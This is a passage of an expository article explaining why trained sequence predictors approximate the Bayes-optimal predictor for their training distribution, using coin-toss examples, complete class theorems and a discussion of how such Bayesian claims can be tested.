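# Trained predictors as approximately Bayes-optimal relative to their training distribution

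## How minimizing loss produces a Bayes predictor

A neural network that makes predictions, such as the next word in a text or the next toss of a coin, learns through small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. Each change is meant to lower a loss, which is high when the network gave little probability to what happened next. It is usually impossible to write down in advance the rule the network will end up with, but training pushes it toward the predictor with the lowest possible expected loss. Learning theory shows that this is the predictor a Bayesian statistician would build if they knew how the training data was generated. It starts from the probabilities with which the different data sources occur in training, updates them by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and averages the sources' predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities. A network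 that gets close to the minimum loss must therefore predict approximately as that statistician would on typical training data, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a report from the AI company DeepMind, gives the full argument. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) applies it to large language models, and argues that training on text from many kinds of source also produces a procedure for inferring the kind of source from the prompt. This is hard to check on a language model because nobody can write down the distribution its training text came from or compute the exact Bayesian answer. Both are easy for a coin, which is enough for the whole derivation.

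### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, and a predictor gives a probability for heads before each toss. The usual training loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit whichever way the coin lands. A forecast of 0.9 for heads has a loss of 0.15 bits if the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits if it lands tails, and a forecast of 1 that turns out wrong has an infinite loss. The probability the predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each outcome in turn, so the total loss on the sequence is minus the logarithm of that probability.

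A task is a hidden process that generates a sequence, such as a coin with a fixed bias. A prior gives each possible task a probability before the first toss. The examples that follow use two priors. Under the uniform prior, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under the two-coin prior, the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with probability one half each. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which is the probability of each coin given the tosses so far. A coin's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would produce those tosses.

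The trainer draws a coin from the prior, tosses it (say) a hundred times, and has the network predict each toss from the ones before it. The trainer then adds up the log loss, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, clears the network's memory, and repeats the process with a new coin. Nothing in the input identifies the coin. This is a form of meta-learning, in which the network learns how to adapt to a new task by training on many others. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the forecasts still change during a sequence because the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes from its input) carry a record of the earlier tosses. Researchers use the term in-context learning for this kind of improvement on a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights.

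### From average loss to Bayes' rule

Write θ for a task, P(θ) for its prior probability, x for a whole sequence of tosses, and P(x|θ) for the probability that task θ produces x. Let q(x) be the probability that the network gives to x, the product of its successive forecasts. Ortega and colleagues follow the order in which the data arise. Drawing a task yields θ with probability P(θ). Drawing a sequence from that task yields x with probability P(x|θ). The loss on x is −log q(x). Averaged over both draws, the expected loss is

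`L(q) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x|θ) · (−log q(x))`

The last factor contains x but not θ, since the network has no access to the coin's identity. One can therefore sum over the tasks first, and they collapse into a single distribution over sequences, the mixture

`m(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x|θ)`

This mixture is the training distribution: the probability of meeting x in training, whichever coin it came from. (For a continuous range of biases an integral replaces the sum.) The expected loss is now −Σ m(x) log q(x), with the sum running over all sequences. Adding and subtracting log m(x) splits it in two:

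`L(q) = −Σ_x m(x) log m(x) + Σ_x m(x) log( m(x) / q(x) )`

The term on the left is the entropy of the training distribution, which measures how unpredictable its sequences are. It does not contain q, so training cannot lower it. The term on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from m to q, usually written D(m‖q). It is the average, over sequences drawn from m, of the logarithm of the sequence's probability under m divided by its probability under q. Li and Teng (2026) start their study of imperfect networks from the same split in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*.

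The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and m agree on every sequence. This follows from ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. We set z = q(x)/m(x) and average over sequences drawn from m. The average of ln(q(x)/m(x)), which is minus the divergence in natural units, is at most the average of q(x)/m(x) − 1, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So the lowest attainable loss is the entropy, and only the mixture attains it. Any other predictor's loss is higher by D(m‖q), which is its gap to Bayes. For four tosses under the uniform prior, the entropy is 3.64 bits. A predictor that always predicts one half has a loss of exactly 4 bits, so its gap to Bayes is 0.36 bits.

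It remains to get from whole sequences to the next toss. Dividing the mixture probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one gives

`m(next | past) = m(past, next) / m(past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past)`

The second equality follows from writing m(past, next) as a sum over tasks of P(θ) P(past|θ) P(next|θ, past) and dividing by m(past), since P(θ) P(past|θ) / m(past) is the posterior by Bayes' rule. The best forecast is therefore an average of the tasks' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ortega and colleagues warn against reading the mixture as a static average, because its weights change with every observation, and this change is how the predictor adapts. Bayes' rule also emerges from counting training sequences. Among all those that begin with heads, heads, heads, tails, some came from coins that favor heads and a few from coins that favor tails,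 in the proportions given by the posterior. The fraction of these sequences that continue with heads is the posterior-weighted forecast, and a network minimizes log loss by matching this fraction.

Under the two-coin prior, the coin with bias 0.8 produces that opening with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and the coin with bias 0.2 produces it with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The ratio is 16 to 1 and the prior odds are even, so the posterior probabilities are 16/17 and 1/17. The forecast for heads is (16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 13/17, or 0.765. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to θ³(1−θ), whose mean is 4/6, or 0.667. (In general, after h heads in n tosses, the uniform prior gives Laplace's formula, (h+1)/(n+2).) Two networks trained with the same loss and given the same four tosses should therefore differ by about ten percentage points because they were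 trained on different distributions of coins.

"Best" here means best on average, so another predictor can do better on a particular sequence. On heads, heads, heads, tails, the uniform-prior predictor has a total loss of 4.32 bits and the two-coin predictor 4.20, while a predictor that always answers one half loses only 4. A low loss is also weak evidence of which prior a network has learned. On four-toss sequences from uniformly drawn coins, the two-coin predictor's expected loss is only 0.012 bits above the minimum, even though some of its forecasts are off by ten percentage points. To tell the two predictors apart, one has to look at their forecasts or use longer sequences, where the excess loss from the wrong prior grows.

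The mixture also adapts quickly. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any single term, so m(x) ≥ P(θ) P(x|θ) for every task θ. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss on any sequence is at most log(1/P(θ)) more than that of a predictor that knew θ from the start. With the two-coin prior, that is 1 bit in total, however long the sequence. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses this inequality to show that the mixture's forecasts converge to those of the true source, provided the prior gives that source positive weight.

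The argument also works with squared loss. Given the data so far, the expected error of a guess a for an unknown quantity equals (a − posterior mean)² plus the posterior variance, so the best guess is the posterior mean. For a coin with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the posterior mean of the next toss is the probability of heads, so the answers are again 4/6 and 13/17. The choice of loss matters more when the target is a real number, as in regression, because squared loss elicits only the mean and not the spread around it. The mean may also be a value that no task has. For example, 0.765 (13/17) is not the bias of either coin. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) uses the same identity to divide a network's error into its gap to Bayes, which training can shrink, and the posterior variance, which it cannot. If the target is the coin's bias,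 that variance, which only more tosses can reduce, is 0.020 after three heads and a tail under the two-coin prior and 0.032 under the uniform one.

The trainer fixes the prior by choosing how to draw the coins, so the analyst cannot fit it afterwards. This constraint makes the result informative, because complete class theorems in decision theory show that nearly any sensible predictor is optimal under some prior.

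### What a real network needs

The derivation minimizes over all possible predictors and uses exact averages, whereas a real network has limited capacity, an imperfect training procedure and a finite dataset. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) gives two conditions for a network to reach the minimum anyway. Some setting of its weights must reproduce the Bayes predictor (realizability), and training must find such a setting (convergence). The network also needs enough training data.

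Realizability depends on memory. A predictor without memory gives the same forecast at a given position whatever came before, and Genewein and colleagues prove that no such predictor can in general match the mixture, however large the network. Under the two-coin prior, its best strategy is to predict one half every time, which loses 1 bit per toss. The Bayes predictor soon identifies the coin, and its loss falls to about 0.72 bits per toss. The memory doesn't need to hold much. For coins, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, so heads-tails and tails-heads can lead to the same internal state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, a type that carries a memory state from one step to the next, on coin sequences of length 10. They plotted its memory states along two main directions, and the plot resembled the grid of head and tail counts expected from the theory. They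 judged the likeness by eye, and they note that the loss doesn't force a network to use the smallest possible set of states, so runs from different random starting weights can arrive at different sets.

Convergence is the more delicate condition. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimizer, and a network that only comes close can still predict rare sequences badly. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 training sequences come from a fair coin and one comes from a two-headed coin, with 100 tosses per sequence. The Bayes predictor starts with a probability of heads near one half, assigns the two coins about equal probability after ten straight heads, and soon afterwards predicts heads with probability close to one. Its total log loss on the two-headed coin is about 10 bits, while a network that always predicts one half loses 100 bits. Yet averaged over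 the training distribution, the network's loss exceeds the Bayes predictor's by only 0.09 bits per sequence, against an unavoidable loss of about 99.9. The average loss would therefore hardly show that the network has learned nothing about the rare coin.

Li and Teng prove that this pattern is general. Let η be a network's gap to Bayes. Averaged over tasks at their training frequencies, imperfect training adds prediction error of order η at most. For a single task with prior probability w, however, the total error can reach order log(1/w) + η/w, and they construct cases where it does. In the example, η/w is 0.09 divided by 0.001, or 90, which is about the network's excess loss in bits on the two-headed coin. They conclude that anyone who cares about a rare family of tasks should raise its share of the training data, because the guarantee for that family then depends on the new share rather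 than the original one. A network can therefore be approximately Bayes-optimal on average and still fail completely on a task that its training data included.

Training on a finite dataset replaces the exact average loss with an average over the sequences in the dataset, and this moves the minimum. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, observe that the log loss on a finite dataset is lowest for the dataset's own empirical distribution, provided the network can represent it, and that this distribution approaches the true one only as the data grow without limit. With 1,000 distinct sequences of 100 tosses, the minimizer gives each of them probability 1/1,000 and all others zero. Once the tosses so far match only one training sequence, it predicts every remaining toss with probability 1. On a new sequence, one of those predictions will almost surely be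 wrong, which makes the log loss infinite. Li and Teng show that for this reason the expected gap in loss from the Bayes predictor can be infinite for every finite number of training sequences, even though the probability of a gap much larger than limited capacity and imperfect optimization already cause falls exponentially with the number of sequences.

A shortage of tasks has a similar effect even when tosses are unlimited. Suppose the trainer draws only two coins from the uniform prior, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and trains on endless fresh tosses of these two. A Bayes predictor whose prior contains only these two coins answers 0.765 after three heads and a tail, while one that uses the original uniform prior answers 0.667. The first has lower loss on the training data, but the second will on average have lower loss on the next coin the trainer draws. Either could be called the Bayes predictor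 for this training run, so studies of such cases name them separately, as the memorizing and the generalizing predictor.

How fast the gap closes as tasks accumulate depends on the network. Wakayama and Suzuki derive a bound for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that weights all earlier examples equally. Apart from logarithmic factors the bound is

`K^(−2α/d) + K/(pN) + 1/N`

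where N is the number of training prompts, each with its own freshly drawn task, p is the number of examples per prompt, K is the number of features that the network learns, d is the effective dimension of an example and α measures smoothness. More features shrink the left-hand term and inflate the middle one, the familiar trade between flexibility and overfitting. The term 1/N does not contain p at all, so in this guarantee longer prompts cannot fully make up for too few tasks. It is an upper limit, for training that actually finds the best fit to the data, and a particular network may do better.

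### A different Bayesian claim about networks

With limited data, many functions fit equally well, and the architecture and initial weights help determine which of them training finds. A separate claim in the literature is that training itself resembles Bayesian updating. In the derivation above, the prior is over tasks and comes from the training data, and the update takes place in the activations as a finished network processes a sequence. In the claim about training, the prior is over the functions a network might compute and comes from the architecture and random initialization, and the update is the training run. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) argued that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, performs approximate Bayesian inference over a model's parameters if it runs with a constant step size and suitable settings.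 *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) measured how often SGD arrived at particular functions that fit the training set, compared this with the functions' posterior probabilities under the untrained network's prior, and concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser". *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) formulates the strongest version of the claim, that training draws samples from the exact posterior, and considers it probably false for real networks. The claims about tasks and training are logically independent, so a network whose training doesn't resemble Bayesian updating will still output 13/17 if it reaches the minimum of the two-coin loss. The claims can also be combined. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models training as a posterior update, under a prior that favors simple solutions, over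 candidate predictors that are each Bayesian about tasks.

### What follows for new inputs

People mostly want to know how a trained network will respond to a new input. How much the derivation helps predict that response depends on the sense in which the input is new.

The average in the loss covers every task in the training distribution, including those absent from the training set. Under the uniform prior, the next coin might have a bias of 0.3137, which no coin in training had, and (h+1)/(n+2) is still the right forecast. Moderate changes in how often the tasks occur also do little harm. If the 0.8 coin turns up nine times in ten instead of half the time, the two-coin predictor still starts from even odds. But no task has become more than 1.8 times as frequent as in training, so the same one-line argument as before caps the extra loss at log 1.8, or 0.85 bits, over the whole sequence.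 For a network with a gap η, Li and Teng prove a bound of order log C + Cη, where C is the largest factor by which any task has become more frequent.

The prior also limits what the network's input can make it do. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) used the same two coin distributions. They trained recurrent networks and transformers on uniformly drawn coins, then froze the weights and searched for a prefix, a short input placed before the tosses, that would make the network optimal for a new target. Because they had chosen the training prior, they could predict the results. If the target is a single coin with bias 0.2, a long enough run of tosses in the right proportion will narrow the posterior to that coin. If the target is an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, no run of tosses can produce the right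 posterior, because a posterior that starts from the uniform prior always has a single peak and the target has two. In the experiments, no prefix made the networks optimal for the mixture, but retraining the weights did. This is good evidence for the account, because it predicts this specific failure, which a general belief that prompting is flexible would not.

A task can lie outside the training family even though its sequences have positive probability in training. One example is a fair coin presented to the two-coin predictor. Each head multiplies the posterior odds in favor of the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. The forecast is 0.5 with no lead, 0.68 with a lead of one, 0.765 with a lead of two, and 0.79 with a lead of three. In a series of fair tosses, the lead is a random walk that tends to drift away from zero.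 After 100 tosses it is typically about 8 in either direction, which puts the odds at about 65,000 to 1. Most of the time, therefore, the posterior strongly favors one of the two biased coins, although the actual coin is fair. When the lead changes sides, the forecast swings between about 0.8 and about 0.2. Near either value, the average loss is about 1.32 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a constant forecast of 0.5. More data do not correct this, whereas the uniform-prior predictor settles at 0.5 on the same tosses.

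The swinging is a definite prediction because every finite sequence of heads and tails has positive probability under the two-coin mixture, which fixes the minimizer's forecast. But training constrains an actual network very little on rare sequences. An even split occurs in about 15 percent of training sequences after four tosses, but in only roughly one in 60 billion after a hundred. In practice, training will never include an even split that long, and the network's predictions there have almost no effect on its loss. Ortega and colleagues therefore limit their claim that the network matches the mixture to the most probable sequences. If a network does swing on long runs of fair tosses, it has extended a rule that the loss enforced only on common inputs to rare ones.

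Some inputs have probability zero in training, which puts them outside the support of the training distribution. Suppose the prior contains only a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. A head followed by a tail is then impossible, and the formula for the next forecast divides zero by zero. The expected loss doesn't include the network's forecasts after such a beginning, so a network can make any forecast there and still minimize the loss perfectly. The derivation therefore implies nothing about these inputs. The same is true of sequences longer than any in training. If a network that has counted correctly for 100 tosses, the most it saw in training, keeps counting at toss 101, that is because of its architecture and not the loss. In the 2023 experiments of Genewein and colleagues, on coins whose bias jumped at hidden moments, networks trained on 256 tosses got worse on sequences of up to 4,096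 tosses but did not break down. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, held up best, with or without an added memory stack.

In the prompting study, Genewein and colleagues also tried "soft" prefixes, made of vectors of arbitrary numbers that stand for neither heads nor tails and never occur in training. With six such vectors as a prefix, a transformer trained on coins with uniformly drawn biases predicted the 0.2 coin optimally, which the best sequence of six real tosses could not achieve. Soft prefixes even made untrained networks with random weights predict well. The Bayesian account implies that the real prefix will fall short, because six tosses carry too little information to single out one coin from a uniform prior. The success of soft prefixes depends on the network's internal mechanics, which cannot be inferred from the training distribution.

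## When calling a predictor Bayesian says nothing

The Bayes predictor in the derivation has a definite prior, which the trainer fixed by choosing how to draw the coins. People often claim only that a forecaster, an animal or a trained network behaves like a Bayesian under some prior. This is almost always true, so it carries almost no information. Decision theory shows that a suitable prior exists for nearly any rule that is not dominated, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. If the analyst can also choose the tasks, a suitable prior exists for practically every forecaster, even a dominated one.

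### Reading a prior off a choice

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, compared decision rules by their risk, which is a rule's expected loss in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any world and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Even a rule that does very well in one far-fetched world and badly in all the others can be admissible. A Bayes rule minimizes the average risk across worlds, weighted by a prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews the complete class theorems, which connect admissible rules to Bayes rules. In the simplest case, with finitely many worlds and finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and every Bayes rule whose prior gives each world positive probability is admissible.

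Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) illustrates the proof with two worlds and a few actions, each with a payoff in each world. Action A pays 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, B pays 10 and 1, and C pays 2 in both. Neither A nor B dominates C, because each does worse than C in one world. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B gives an expected payoff of 5.5 in both worlds, so this mixture dominates C. C is also not optimal under any prior. If the first world has probability w, A's expected payoff is 10 − 9w and B's is 1 + 9w, and the larger of the two is always at least 5.5.

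This leaves A, B and their mixtures. Plotted with the first world's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical, they form a straight segment from (1, 10) to (10, 1). A theorem about convex sets guarantees that one can draw a line through any admissible point with every achievable payoff on or to one side of it and every possible improvement on the other. The direction perpendicular to the line is a pair of non-negative numbers, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives the prior. For a mixture of A and B, the only such line runs along the segment, and the prior is one half for each world. At A itself many lines work, corresponding to every probability w of the first world from 0 to one half. A person who picks A has therefore acted like a Bayesian who considers the second world at least as likely as the first, even if they chose without considering how likely either world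 was.

Forecasts work the same way. Suppose the coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. A forecast of 0.35 for heads on the first toss is the Bayes forecast under a prior that gives the 0.8 bias probability ¼, because ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.35. No prior over these two biases gives a forecast of 0.9, and a forecast of 0.8 has lower expected log loss whichever bias the coin has. But if an analyst can also choose the possible biases, they can add 0.95, and then some prior does give 0.9.

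### Rules without an ordinary prior

When there are infinitely many worlds, an admissible rule need not be a Bayes rule. Wald's theorems require, roughly, that the worlds form a closed and bounded set and that losses vary continuously across them. Duanmu and Roy give a standard example where these conditions fail, which is estimating the center of a bell curve under squared error. The sample mean is admissible, but no prior makes it the Bayes estimate. With one observation x of variance 1 and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, the Bayes estimate is xK/(K+1), which is closer to zero than x and approaches x only as K grows without limit. The sample mean is thus a limit of Bayes rules. Under suitable conditions every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, and *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) proves such a result for forecasts that consist of a whole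 probability distribution. But a limit of Bayes rules need not be admissible. Charles Stein showed that when the unknown center has three or more coordinates, another rule dominates the sample mean, although the sample mean is still a limit of Bayes rules.

Demski claimed that every admissible rule has a non-dogmatic prior, meaning one that doesn't rule out any possible world from the start. A commenter on Demski's post gave a very small counterexample, in which a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The forecaster gives a probability p for heads, and the loss is (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Always forecasting p = 0 is admissible, because every other forecast does worse when the coin lands tails. But if heads has prior probability w, the best forecast is p = w, so p = 0 requires w = 0. That prior is dogmatic because it rules out the world where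 the coin lands heads, and updating by Bayes' rule can never bring that world back. Demski conceded the objection but suspected that the claim might still hold if the number of actions was finite.

Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, cite a textbook theorem for problems with finitely many worlds and finitely many rules, together with mixtures of those rules. In these problems, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior that gives every world positive weight. If the forecaster in the example may use only whole percentages, p = 0 beats p = 0.01 whenever the prior probability of heads, w, is below 1 in 200, so p = 0 is optimal when w is 1 in 1,000. For the general case, they use infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that every admissible rule is optimal among ordinary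 rules under a prior that gives each world positive, perhaps infinitesimal, weight. In the coin example, moving from 0 to a forecast p changes the expected loss by p² − 2pw, which is positive for every ordinary p above zero if w is infinitesimal.

The theorems apply even to a forecaster who ignores all evidence. Training on log loss is far more restrictive. If one coin in a million lands heads, a forecast of zero probability for heads has infinite expected loss, so it is not Bayes-optimal under the trainer's prior.

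### A prior for every forecaster

Admissibility rules out some behavior once the worlds are fixed, but an analyst who can choose the tasks freely can remove that restriction for forecasters of sequences. Any procedure that gives probabilities for the next toss after every possible past also gives a probability q(x) for every finite sequence x, which is the product of its successive forecasts. These probabilities are automatically consistent with one another, so the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Fortini and Petrone (2024) discuss in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, extends them to a unique distribution over infinite sequences. If that distribution replaces the training distribution in the derivation, the gap to Bayes is D(q‖q) = 0, so every such procedure is the Bayes predictor for its own distribution.

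Even the gambler's fallacy can be described as Bayesian learning. A gambler who expects tosses to alternate might give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, 0.3 after a head and 0.7 after a tail. Over two tosses, these forecasts give heads-heads and tails-tails a probability of 0.15 each, and heads-tails and tails-heads 0.35 each. We can treat the four sequences as four tasks with these prior probabilities. If the first toss lands heads, Bayes' rule eliminates the two sequences that begin with tails, and heads-heads has a posterior probability of 0.15/0.50, or 0.3, which matches the gambler's forecast. The gambler's fallacy is therefore exact Bayesian updating under this prior, however real coins behave. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) states, "The Bayesian nature of a prediction procedure does not depend on the data distribution."

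This sense of "Bayesian" excludes only inconsistent forecasts. The gambler's separate forecasts multiply to 0.15, so if the gambler also gave two heads in a row a probability of 0.4, no prior could account for both answers. A network that outputs probabilities for the next symbol cannot be inconsistent in this way if we look only at those outputs, so even an untrained network with random weights is Bayesian in this sense.

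The claim gains content once the analyst restricts the tasks. If every task must be a coin with a fixed bias, a sequence's probability can depend only on its numbers of heads and tails, a property called exchangeability. Conversely, by de Finetti's representation theorem, every exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences of tosses is a mixture of such coins, for exactly one prior over the biases. The gambler's distribution is not exchangeable, because it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.105 and heads-tails-heads a probability of 0.245.

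Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a coin forecaster's predictions to come from some prior over biases. The forecast must depend only on the counts so far, and the next two tosses must always be as likely to come out heads-tails as tails-heads. A forecaster that gives 0.8 to whichever side is in the lead, and 0.5 when the sides are level, meets the first condition but not the second. After one head, it gives heads-tails a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and tails-heads a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so no prior over biases can produce its forecasts.

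It is easy to confuse the empty claim that a predictor is Bayesian with a substantive one. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) validly turns the rule that tomorrow's high temperature will equal today's into a Bayesian predictor by centering a normal distribution on today's value. It then uses de Finetti's theorem to conclude that the predictor is a mixture of sources whose outputs are independent and identically distributed. But the theorem requires an exchangeable sequence, and this one is not exchangeable because the forecast depends on which temperature came last.

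### The same behavior from different procedures

These theorems constrain what a predictor outputs but not how it arrives at the output. *Winning isn't enough* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) makes this point about arguments for Bayesian rationality in general. An agent that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it had a prior and a utility function, but it need not represent or calculate with either. The prior that fits its choices may have nothing to do with the beliefs it endorses. The paper describes an agent that finds the plans permitted by ranges of probabilities and picks one by some further principle. Such an agent can avoid sure losses without following the Bayesian procedure.

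A commenter on Demski's post gave another example, from bargaining. Nash bargaining, a standard method for dividing gains between two parties, selects an outcome such that no alternative is better for both. One can always find weights under which that outcome maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but only after the method has selected it. The commenter called the weights "a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure" and extended the criticism to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed.

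Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, goes further in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He argues against using the ideal Bayesian reasoner as a guide to thinking about less capable reasoners, including humans and AI systems. He imagines a version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical machine that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. The table contains the optimal action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. For a million years the machine would act like an ideal superintelligent agent, yet studying it would reveal little about advanced AI, because looking up an entry is nothing like reasoning. Ngo warns that an idealized version of a process can be a different kind of thing from the process itself, and he thinks this is true of the ideal Bayesian. To cover every way the universe might be, it would have to list all possible computer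 programs and run each one up to the latest observation, and a limited mind's reasoning is not a scaled-down version of that process.

In an invented dialogue in the same post, a character tries to become more Bayesian by imitating the ideal literally. An ideal Bayesian gives every skeptical hypothesis some probability, states its degrees of belief to infinitely many digits, and gains nothing from making predictions before the evidence arrives. Copying any of these traits is a bad idea for a human. The other character keeps explaining which features of the ideal to copy and which to ignore, relying on ordinary good sense rather than Bayes' rule.

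Coin tossing shows how far the warning applies to trained predictors. A lookup table with a forecast for every possible sequence of past tosses would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries to cover 100 tosses. A program that outputs (h+1)/(n+2), where h is the number of heads in n tosses, makes identical forecasts with almost no memory. The ideal forecast takes little computation in this case, so a network could plausibly carry out something close to it. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for human language, and the ideal calculation there may have little in common with what a network does.

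One commenter compared the ideal Bayesian to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine theoretically possible. A good engine designer knows the Carnot limit, even though writing down the equations doesn't improve an engine. The comparison fits a network trained on coin flips rather well, with the Bayes predictor's expected loss as the limit. But the Carnot limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works, so you can't infer from it whether the engine uses pistons or turbines. Similarly, you can't infer the network's internal mechanism from the lowest possible loss.

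Another commenter replied sarcastically that by Ngo's reasoning one should also give up linear approximations, thermodynamics and the analysis of algorithms on very large inputs, since all of them study a limit to understand finite cases. A further reply pointed out that such limits sometimes mislead, since the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are impractical at realistic sizes. Each new use of a limit therefore needs its own evidence, even if the method has worked in other fields.

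A more modest defense was that Bayesian models are useful fictions. Economists and political scientists describe people as making good decisions given their beliefs and preferences, without supposing that anyone computes a posterior. Similar models could reveal failures common to many limited agents. Ngo expected this to work only for very simple models, and he suspected that people rely on Bayesian tools because they have no others. The commenter answered that the dispute had to be settled separately for each application. That seems right, because a fiction's success in game theory or failure in psychology doesn't show whether it predicts a given network's forecasts.

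Ngo complained that the Bayesian ideal is not falsifiable, and one reply was that it would fail if something outperformed it where its behavior can be calculated. That cannot happen for average loss under a known training distribution, because the derivation proves that the Bayes predictor is best. If another method reliably beat it, that would show only that the analyst had the distribution wrong. The claim that a particular network approximates the Bayes predictor can still be false. The derivation also shows that training on log loss pushes a network toward a Bayes predictor, which weakens Ngo's argument that the success of huge neural networks, which have little theory behind them, is a reason to doubt Bayesianism.

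The philosopher Arnon Levy argues that Bayesian models of cognition cannot show that people are Bayes-rational, because the models appeal to approximations. This is less of a problem for networks trained on known distributions, since researchers can measure, in bits, how closely a network approximates the Bayes-optimal predictor.

### What makes the claim testable

The result about training can be tested, unlike the empty claim that a predictor is "Bayesian for some prior", because the prior is fixed in advance. If a network trained on coins with uniformly drawn biases outputs 0.765 instead of 0.667 after three heads and a tail, the claim that it matches the Bayesian prediction for its training distribution is false, even though the two-coin prior would fit that answer perfectly. A researcher may then propose a different prior, but must test it on fresh data, since the old data suggested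 it. When nobody can write down the training distribution, as with ordinary text, a researcher can still test an assumed prior by stating it before looking at the results.

Researchers can also estimate the prior that a network has learned. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) let a trained transformer continue a sequence by sampling from its own forecasts, then recorded the fraction of ones in the completed sequence. Over many runs, the spread of these fractions approximates the network's posterior over the bias, or its prior if the runs start without a prompt. For a transformer trained on binary sequences with uniformly drawn biases, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered posterior closely tracked the exact one. This is evidence for the Bayesian account because the researchers had chosen the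 uniform prior before measuring. A recovered prior alone would prove little. The alternating gambler's continuations would nearly all settle at half heads, which suggests a firm belief in a fair coin, yet the gambler never forecasts 0.5 after the first toss.

A successful prediction is stronger evidence when a plausible rival would have failed. For example, a uniform prior over a coin's bias has the same mean, variance and symmetry as a prior that gives probability one half each to biases of about 0.211 and 0.789. The two priors therefore give identical forecasts on every sequence of up to three tosses, and even millions of three-toss sequences could not distinguish them. After three heads, their forecasts for the fourth toss differ slightly, with the uniform prior giving heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.778. After ten heads, the forecasts are 0.917 and about 0.789. Aswadi and colleagues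 give a similar example from regression, in which two priors lead to the same average prediction, although results cluster around a single value under one and form two separate clusters under the other, so a study that compares only averages would count both as confirmed.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) proposes a Bayesian formula for how language models improve as a prompt includes more examples. The formula fits, but non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well, so the paper does not conclude that language models are Bayesian learners. The Bayesian formula did seem better at extrapolating from a few examples to many, which is stronger evidence than the fit because the extrapolated points were not used to fit the curve. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), Feder and Urbanke specify the complete training prior and evaluate the transformer and the Bayes predictor on the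 same opening sequences, so neither can look better just because it got easier data.

Finally, the test has to include data the network did not train on. Successful training produces low loss on common training sequences even if the network has only memorized them. The lookup table and the counting program make the same predictions for every past for which training has filled in the table, but they differ on pasts that never came up, where the table's entries are arbitrary. New coins from the same distribution, rare sequences and sources outside the training family are progressively harder tests. Expecting Bayesian behavior even on inputs outside the support of the training distribution requires an added assumption about how the network extends its rule. Passing a test on such inputs supports that assumption, and failing it doesn't refute the derivation. The cases that follow meet these conditions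 to very different degrees, and coin flips meet them best because the exact Bayes forecast is known for every sequence.

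## Recurrent networks on coin flips and bandits

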